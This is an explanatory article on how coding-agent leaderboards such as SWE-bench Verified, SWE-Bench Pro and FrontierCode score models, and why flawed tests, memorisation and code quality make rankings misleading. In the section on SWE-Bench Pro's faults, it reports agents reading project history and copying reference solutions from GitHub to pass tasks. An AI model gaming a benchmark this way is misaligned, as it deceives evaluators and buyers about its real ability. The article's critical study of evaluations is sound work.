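# Why public coding leaderboards can mislead engineers choosing a language model

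## How coding leaderboards produce a score and how teams use it

A coding leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems, which run on language models, by their scores on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading attempts at them. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that a system passes. Papers whose tasks come from real software projects often call this the resolve rate.

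Most current boards test coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, so it can try a change, see the result and try again. Companies that sell models quote leaderboard scores at launch, and engineering teams look at the same scores when they choose a model.

### One task, from bug report to verdict

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench in 2023, and several later benchmarks copy its design. In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how a task works.

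Each SWE-bench task begins with an issue, a bug report or request for a change, on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. A programmer answered the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge. SWE-bench includes only cases from 12 Python projects where the merged pull request also added or changed automated tests, because new attempts can't be graded without them.

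One of the 500 tasks comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its issue is titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment" and consists of a few lines of code. A user had passed the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS`, which turns strings into mathematical expressions. Python stopped with an error because the function tried to read the variable `kern` before it had a value.

The agent receives only the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole collection of code) as it stood before the fix, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark's builders hold back the original human-written change, called the reference solution or gold patch, and the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests. SWE-bench uses the label FAIL_TO_PASS for tests that fail on the old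 code and pass once the human fix is in place. For the sympy task, the pull request added a line checking that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now gives `2*x/(x-1)`. The remaining tests, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the fix. They are regression tests, meant to catch a change that repairs one thing and breaks another.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it must stop. Brand and Denain describe a harness called SWE-agent, which gives the model a file viewer showing 100 lines at a time, an editor with a built-in error checker, and a command for searching a directory. On the sympy task, an agent might search for `kernS`, open the file, reproduce the error, edit a few lines and run the example again. The recorded sequence of these actions is called the agent's trajectory.

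When the agent finishes, a grader decides whether the attempt passes, here using only the hidden tests. It applies the agent's code change to the repository and runs both groups of tests. The attempt passes only if every test passes, so a change that fixes `kernS` but breaks another tested function scores zero, the same as a change that does nothing. Nobody reads the code or compares it with the reference solution, so an agent can pass with a solution the original programmer never thought of. The trajectory doesn't affect the result either, though some newer boards examine it to catch agents that copied the answer. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for example, requires a trajectory for every passing attempt.

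### From 500 verdicts to a rank

Each of the 500 tasks is worth a fifth of a percentage point. When OpenAI released the subset, its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% in the best harness that OpenAI tried, which is 166 passes. The percentage shows how many tasks the model passed but nothing else about the run, including which tasks they were. The number of tasks run also needs checking, because testers do not always run the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 tasks that work reliably on Epoch's own machines.

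The simplest way to rank models is to sort them by percentage score, but some boards are more careful. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* shows a margin of error beside each score and defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning that the low end of their range is above the high end of its own. The top three rows are Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5%, GPT-5.4 at 59.1% and Muse Spark at 55.0%, with margins of 3.1 to 3.6 points. By Scale's rule all three share first place, though a reader who glances at the table would see them as first, second and third.

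### The main boards in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified was long the score that model makers quoted. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it retracted that recommendation in July. Both boards are still online. SWE-Bench Pro keeps the two groups of hidden tests but uses larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and feed the main board, 276 come from startups' private code and have their own board, and 858 are held in reserve. According to Morph, a vendor that tracks these scores, Scale released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro in September 2026 with 642 validated public tasks.

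Terminal-Bench began in 2025, led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Each task consists of a written instruction, a prepared computer environment and a script that tests the result. The subjects range from software engineering to machine learning and system administration. The maintainers revise the benchmark often. A change in the first digit of the version number means everyone must run the tasks again, while a change in the second means old attempts only need regrading. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Version 4.1 kept the same 66 tasks and corrected the graders.

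FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks, and the grading estimates whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, replaced version 1.1 with larger tasks and stricter grading. Its headline figure is an average score, not a pass rate. An attempt that fails any essential check gets zero, and one that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%, so between 45.5% and 65% of its attempts passed every essential check.

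The fourth board, the Coding Agent Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines other benchmarks. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines the current version, 2.1 (November 2026), as the equal-weight average of the firm's own runs of three benchmarks: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1, and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a set of questions about how a given codebase behaves.

| Board | Tasks | How an attempt is graded | Attempts per task |
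|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Test script, pass or fail | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | Hidden tests, pass or fail | Not stated on the board |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Tests and a list of criteria; zero, or 70–100% | 5 in version 1.1 |
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | 322 across three benchmarks | Average of the three benchmark scores | 3 |

The figure of five attempts for Terminal-Bench comes from the instructions for its version 2.1 board, and the maintainers still counted successes out of five when they prepared version 4.0. The FrontierCode figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition may have changed it since.

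The index weights its three benchmarks equally, although they differ in size. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, so one Terminal-Bench task moves the index twice as far as one FrontierCode task. The index also combines two pass rates with an average score that gives partial credit, which makes it hard to say what an index value of 50 is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis publishes the three component scores beside the total, and those are more useful to a reader who wants to know what a system can do.

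These leaderboards change quickly. The Coding Agent Index started in May 2026 and reached its eighth version in November. SWE-Bench Pro, one of its original components, stayed in the index until June. A new version can also change the rankings. Among the eight models that Cognition lists on both versions of FrontierCode, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 with 50.0% and sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. A score is therefore nearly useless for comparison without its version number.

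### How scores enter a purchase

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that anyone who chooses a coding assistant relies on a leaderboard score, even without opening the leaderboard. Ganhotra says that by early 2026, SWE-bench Verified scores were standard material in launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. The essay's central example, a director who reorganises a team because a vendor's slide shows 70%, is imaginary, but Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers as evidence about real buyers.

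The description fits a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, published June 10, 2025, with data as of May 8). Wang and colleagues found that companies increasingly use external benchmarks as a first filter when they choose a model, much as they already used analysts' rankings of ordinary software. This is weaker support than Ganhotra's summary suggests. Their example is LM Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes and is not a coding leaderboard, and they give no percentage for the finding. They also report that internal tests and developers' feedback remain critical, and they quote a buyer who looks at the benchmarks but adds, "you still need to assess yourself." Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in this market because it invests in OpenAI, as Wang and colleagues disclosed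 in their next survey, in January 2026.

The survey shows that teams use public scores to help decide which models to try. It does not show that the scores settle the choice, and it is a year and a half old. Some software companies do select models by benchmark score outright, though on tasks of their own. Replit, whose platform lets people build software by instructing an agent, picks its models with a benchmark described in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026). Replit built it because existing benchmarks test single, fully specified tasks, and many are near saturation, where the best systems pass almost everything.

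Engineers still have good reason to want public scores, which are free to read but expensive to produce. Cognition reports that its developers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 5,000 hours for all 132 tasks. A single Terminal-Bench 4.0 run of Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. Few engineering teams could pay for either, but grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and others support the Terminal-Bench runs.

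A leaderboard score is also the same for every team that reads it, whereas a team's own trial depends on who ran it and which tasks came up that week, and a vendor's demonstration depends on the vendor. A board can hold every entrant to the same rules. Terminal-Bench's maintainers once removed an agent called OB-1 from their board because of its time limits, then restored it to first place after its makers submitted a new run with the correct ones. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) presents this equal treatment as what makes a board useful, and mentions helping users choose an agent as one of the board's purposes. Large differences in score are also informative. Scores on the SWE-Bench Pro board range from 61.5% down to 1.5%, so a team hardly needs its own trial to rule out the model at the bottom.

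### The step from "ranked higher" to "better for us"

A team that adopts the higher-ranked of two models because of its rank is relying on an argument that it seldom writes down. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A pass means that the system did the task properly.
2. The gap between the two scores is real, and would still be there if someone ran the benchmark again.
3. The score belongs to the model, and not to the harness or settings around it.
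4. The benchmark's tasks resemble the team's own work.
5. The number contains what the team needs to know about how the system fails and what it costs.

Conclusion: the higher-ranked model will do more for the team.

None of these has to be perfectly true. The argument concerns a difference between two systems, so errors that affect both equally do little harm. A benchmark that wrongly fails one correct answer in ten can still rank models in the right order if those errors are spread evenly among them. The comparison becomes unreliable when an error favours one model, for example because it saw the answers in training or ran in a harness that its maker had tuned for the test.

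How accurate the premises need to be also depends on the decision. A team that uses a leaderboard to cut twenty candidates to four needs them to be only roughly true, because it is discarding models that are thirty or forty points behind. But when a team is choosing between first and second place, two points apart, a two-point error in one model's favour from any of the five sources is enough to reverse the order.

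## Wrong grades from flawed tests and memorised answers

The first premise is that a pass means the system did the task properly. Hidden tests can undermine this by rejecting correct code (a false failure) or accepting wrong code (a false pass). Even a correct verdict can mislead a buyer, because the model may have reproduced a fix that was in its training data. Researchers call this memorisation or contamination, and it doesn't help a model on a company's private code.

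### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required code details that the issue leaves open. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue does not specify, and the other 5.1% had assorted problems.

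pylint-4551 is an example of a test that is too strict. The issue asks pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The human fix put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the test file crashes on the import before a single test runs, and the attempt fails.

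The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the issue describes. The issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. When that remainder is zero, zero is a solution, but the function missed it. The agent is told only about this bug, but the original pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, and its tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

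These faults remained even though three engineers had reviewed each task in 2024 to remove unfair tests. Such tests are hard to spot because they look reasonable beside the fix they were written for.

Of the 138 tasks, 82 were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model that had never seen the answers failed all 82, it could pass at most 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The top score at the time, 80.9%, is about 405 passes. The leader would then have been about 13 tasks below the limit, leaving hardly any room for better models to score higher.

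OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so 82 is the minimum number of faulty ones. The 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that one of its models kept failing. The faulty tasks don't set a firm ceiling on scores either, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. A leader with 405 passes, 31 of them on faulty tasks, would have passed only 374 of the 418 others, about 89%, and would still have 44 real failures.

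In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue with its hidden tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The paper flagged the 117 tasks (23%) where both models thought some correct fix would fail. Among tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

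The 30 best public entries pass 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the unflagged ones. A typical strict test is therefore hard to pass but not nearly impossible, because agents quite often happen to pick the detail it expects. Harder tasks are flagged more often, but the gap in pass rates is more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failing code was correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen only the tests' unstated requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed attempts, of which 61% passed. In pylint-4661, for instance, the issue names the folder where pylint should keep its data under a published standard, but the original test requires a different one. All 30 entries failed that test and passed the loosened version. Looser tests also let some bad code through. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests for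 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failures became passes, and most of the extra passes they inspected came from incomplete fixes. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed attempts that were correct.

### Answers from the training data

The 31 improbable passes also first led OpenAI to suspect memorisation. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, the web framework. Django added it in 4.1. Strict tests and memorisation make each other worse here, because a model gains more from having seen the answer when the task leaves out details that the tests require.

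To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2 (in its chat version), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to draw the details out of the other model, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the other model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

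All three models reproduced details they could hardly have worked out. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID django-11099, produced the exact change to Django's pattern for checking usernames, with the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind an issue in astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the deleted lines and the comment above them. GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from django-11451, produced the new condition from the fix, `if username is None or password is None`.

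OpenAI calls that last answer the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the new condition at the top of the method. The human fix puts it a few lines lower, after Django has looked for the username under an alternative field name. At the top, the condition would reject users of any site that passes the login name in that other field. GPT-5.2 had evidently seen the fix, but its recall alone would not have produced working code. OpenAI published no count of contaminated tasks, and its questioner had the answers and was trying to extract them. Its examples prove that the three models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how many passes depended on that.

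Later work has tried to measure memorisation. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test in which a model saw only a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well can often guess. An earlier experiment, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), gives a sense of how often models can guess the file. They named the right one for up to 76% of benchmark tasks, but also for up to 53% of material from outside the benchmark.

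The same paper proposes a test that needs no access to training data. The tester has a model solve one task several times in separate sessions and compares the results. Nearly identical solutions would suggest that the model memorised the answer, since solutions it works out afresh should vary. The test would work better on large changes than on one-line fixes, where independent attempts may agree because there is only one sensible line to write.

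Memorisation matters more to a buyer when some models have memorised more than others, and the evidence suggests they have. *E2E-SWE* (2026) covers 186 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a public project from a specification. It measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one task. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. High overlap doesn't establish that an attempt passed because of it, but the results show that exposure to the original code differs greatly between makers.

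Some vendors now correct for memorisation themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Opus 4.7 describe screening three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspect tasks out of the headline scores. That is more honest than counting them, but a vendor's score and a public leaderboard's score on the same benchmark may then cover different tasks.

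### The same faults in the replacement

OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro in February partly because its checks for memorisation had found fewer and milder cases there. No model reproduced a complete reference solution. Scores on the 731 public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the benchmark for broken tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository and a researcher made the final call, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of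 the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

One of the broken tasks asks for a function that writes out the lines of a table of contents. The instructions specify the format to the character, and their examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the instructions fails. It can pass only by ignoring them or knowing the original code.

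OpenAI's two figures imply that the best model passed at least 105 tasks that engineers had called broken. If 249 tasks were broken, 482 were sound, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Some of the broken tasks were easier to pass because their tests checked too little. The engineers listed this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 passes remain on tasks where the tests or instructions should have stopped a model working only from the instructions. Using the agent review's lower counts, the minimum is 26.

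Lucky guesses may account for part of this, but agents were also looking up the answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (May 2026) reports that the prepared environments for SWE-Bench Pro contained each project's full history, including the commit with the fix, and that Claude had been reading it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them.

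Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI (which publishes SWE-Bench Pro) and Reflection AI, present a repaired version of the benchmark. They changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of the 480 had defects in the grading set-up, and many of those repairs only narrowed the tests to the relevant part of a project. Fewer tasks had the faults OpenAI described. In 141, the tests checked for things the instructions never state, and in 15, the tests contradicted the instructions. To check each edited instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to write code from the new text that passed the hidden tests.

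On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%. Some of the improvement comes from fairer grading. For example, the old grader could not apply its tests when an agent had edited a certain settings file, even though every correct solution had to edit that file. Some of it comes from easier tasks, because many repairs tell the agent the exact value or name that the tests require. The strongest models had few real failures left, and defects in the tasks caused much of the gap between their scores on the old version.

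Datacurve, which publishes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-Bench Pro. Its site reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders made 8% false passes and 25% false failures. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 8.5% and 24%, and describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved its task. By the same method, DeepSWE's graders made 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false failures.

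The comparison helps to sell DeepSWE, and the judge was not an engineer. Thirty tasks are also a small sample, about 4% of the public set, so two or three badly broken tasks can shift the result considerably. Still, DeepSWE's design could explain its advantage. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its tasks from scratch, and its hand-written graders check what the program does without requiring one implementation. Datacurve's main finding, that SWE-Bench Pro rejects good code much more often than it accepts bad code, also agrees with OpenAI's and Scale's own reviews. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that a separate audit of the full set found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

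### Wrong code that passes

False passes are harder to find because people rarely investigate successes. The usual method is to write more tests and see which accepted patches fail. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with tests written by a language model. One task is to make seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test covers only the case where both have gaps, so an incorrect patch that crashes when only one has gaps was counted as a pass.

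In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write deliberately flawed fixes that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. Among 30 leading entries, 11,041 patches had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

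That count is probably too high. Yu and colleagues found that their own new tests for 53 tasks required features of the reference solution, the same fault OpenAI had found in the old tests, and they had to correct them. Leaving out those tasks lowers the count of rejected patches to 1,683. The paper's main example is also debatable. In django-10973, the issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test supplies a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had passed the old tests don't convert it. A strict reviewer would call these patches wrong, while someone else might say the issue didn't ask for the conversion. People disagree about how much a programmer should infer from a short bug report, and so about whether such a test is thorough or unfair. None of this covers code that works but that a maintainer would still refuse to merge.

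### What the errors do to the order

The reply that equal errors leave the order of models intact is sound as far as it goes, and a little algebra shows how far. Let *r* be the share of tasks that a system really solves, *a* the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The score is then

*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b* = *b* + *r*(1 − *a* − *b*).

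As long as *a* and *b* are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a higher *r* always gives a higher score, so the ranking is correct. The errors only shrink the gaps between scores. With Datacurve's figures of 24% and 8.5%, the multiplier is 0.675, so a true lead of ten points becomes 6.75 points.

Score comparisons can mislead when *a* or *b* differs between systems. If two systems each solve 60% of the tasks, but the grader rejects 24% of one system's correct solutions and 19% of the other's, their scores are 49% and 52%, a three-point gap caused entirely by grading errors.

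Flawed tests can reject a larger share of one entry's correct solutions than another's. Aggarwal and Hu counted how many failures would become passes under their loosened tests for each of the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified. An entry running GPT-5.2 in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent had 359 passes and would gain 60, while an agent called JoyCode had 373 and would gain 33. If all of the added passes were correct, the original tests had rejected about 14% of the first entry's correct solutions and 8% of JoyCode's. Under the loosened tests, JoyCode would go from 14 tasks ahead to 13 behind.

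Two of the studies above re-ranked the whole top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) also did this in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, but they used a different method. They had an AI agent audit every task, then dropped the ones it judged flawed. These included pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, which the agent identified without access to OpenAI's post.

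| Change to SWE-bench Verified | Effect on scores | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests (Yu and colleagues) | Average fall of 14.6 points; top score falls from 78.8% to 62.2% | All 30 entries move; the first drops to fifth |
| Looser tests on flagged tasks (Aggarwal and Hu) | Gains of 6.6 to 12 points | 28 of 30 entries move, by up to ten places |
| Faulted tasks removed (Wang and colleagues) | Average rise of 9.9% | Top three unchanged; entries in the middle move by up to eight places |

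The number of entries that move exaggerates the effect of a correction, because scores at the top of this board are so close that almost any correction reorders the entries. Yu and colleagues also applied the older, more lenient UTBoost tests to the same 30 entries. Those tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 passing patches, about 1%, yet 24 entries changed places. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an identical order, is a better measure. It was 0.98 with the UTBoost tests and 0.82 with the stricter ones, so even the stricter tests kept the broad order, though nearby entries swapped places. Wang and colleagues' result also depends on how strict the correction is. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most entries moved by two places or fewer.

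More awkwardly, the corrections move some agents in opposite directions. Under the stricter tests, the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code falls from first to fifth, and Atlassian's Rovo Dev falls from third to eighth. Under the looser tests, TRAE rises from third to first and Rovo Dev from sixth to second. (The starting places differ because the two studies used slightly different lists of entries.) One would expect this of agents that do little more than the issue specifies, since they lose when the tests check unstated cases and gain when the tests stop requiring unstated details. That is only a guess about these two, but if it is right, repairing the tests cannot settle their rank until someone decides how much an agent should infer from a short request. A team may well decide that differently for its own code.

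None of these corrections removes memorisation, which is the weakest point in the argument that errors affect all models equally. How much a model has memorised depends on what its maker trained it on and when, so there is no reason to expect competing models to have memorised the same amount. Repairing the tests can even help a model that has seen the fix, if the old tests rejected its recalled answer for an unrelated reason. The cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro stops agents from looking up answers during a run, but Dan and colleagues still list memorisation as a limitation because the public projects and their fixes are older than the models tested.

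## Passing the tests versus code a maintainer would merge

Even if the hidden tests are sound and the model worked out its answer rather than recalling it, a maintainer might not merge a change that passes. SWE-bench's two groups of hidden tests check, imperfectly, whether the change resolves the issue and whether it breaks anything else. A maintainer would also judge the quality of the code by whether it follows the project's conventions, reuses existing code and avoids unrelated edits, none of which SWE-bench tests.

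*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent had to write a `LOG_WARNING()` function and send every warning in the codebase through it. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. Both routes print the same text today, so testing the output doesn't reveal the difference. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The task's criteria treat this as a reason to reject the change.

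### Four maintainers review 296 patches

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how often maintainers would refuse code that passes the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 tasks in runs by Epoch AI. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and METR used the 31 that had failed for a side check.

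The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, and METR divides every acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the normalised rate is 34/68, or 50%. The pass rates need no correction because every human patch passes the hidden tests.

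On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, and the raw acceptance rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply an average pass rate of about 58% and a raw acceptance rate of about 23%, so maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the patches that had passed.

The right gap to use depends on why the maintainers refused a third of the human patches. Normalising makes sense if the refusals were mostly noise that would affect equally good AI patches just as often. The maintainers' average rating of the human patches, 90% of the way to mergeable, gives this some support, but they may have recognised some of the patches and gone easier on them. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars leave out. The normalised gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55%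 and about 30 with a baseline of 81%, so a sizeable gap remains in either case.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests, which probably makes the gap look too big. Its side check supports this assumption, since maintainers accepted a failed patch on only one of 27 issues, but METR did not pick those patches at random. Audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu both found far more correct code among the failures on this benchmark. The two-in-five figure is unaffected because it covers only patches that passed.

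The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

### Why maintainers refused working code

METR's results suggest that maintainers refused a larger share of passing patches from some models than from others, which could change how the models rank. The table shows how many passing patches from each model the maintainers reviewed. It also shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

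| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are practically tied on the tests, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that the time horizons are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the estimates extrapolate beyond it. The difference between a time horizon of two minutes and one of four means little. Still, GPT-5's drop in rank is consistent with the reasons the maintainers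 gave.

Pass rates also don't show what kind of progress a new model has made. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed more tasks again, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, and many of its gains were patches that now worked but fell short on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the pass count barely moved, and the improvement was mostly in code quality. A buyer comparing pass rates would have seen a clear advance with Opus 4 and almost none with Sonnet 4.5.

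METR acknowledges several limits to this finding. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic builds and checks that projects run on each pull request. The issues were old, all the patches came from one harness, and no model was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not argue against using benchmarks to compare models, but it warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

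Refused patches can also range from useless ones to ones that need ten minutes' tidying. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) gives a rough idea of the work involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none mergeable as they stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or type errors.

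The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of those four patches mergeable. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so even the refused patches might have saved time. But the estimate covers only four patches and comes from people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects also have strict standards that, as METR points out, plenty of software doesn't need, so a team writing internal scripts can discount much of the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable.

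### How FrontierCode grades mergeability

Cognition designed FrontierCode to build a maintainer's judgement into an automatic grader. The agent gets a short task description and the project's own rules for tests, formatting and style. For each task, a maintainer writes a weighted list of criteria and marks each one as blocking or non-blocking. Blocking criteria are those a maintainer would require before merging, such as correct behaviour, or sometimes speed or a limit on which files the change may touch, while non-blocking criteria cover things like readability. An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the weights determine the score of an attempt that passes them all.

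Hidden tests and the project's build and style commands cover what can be checked automatically. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail, because a test that passes without the fix doesn't check it. Limits on the files and lines changed catch sprawling edits. A language model reads the change and judges qualities that commands can't measure. For some tasks, another model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose. This avoids a common problem in SWE-bench, where solutions fail because the tests expect names the task never stated. Before a task is accepted, its author tries to cheat the rubric with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it.

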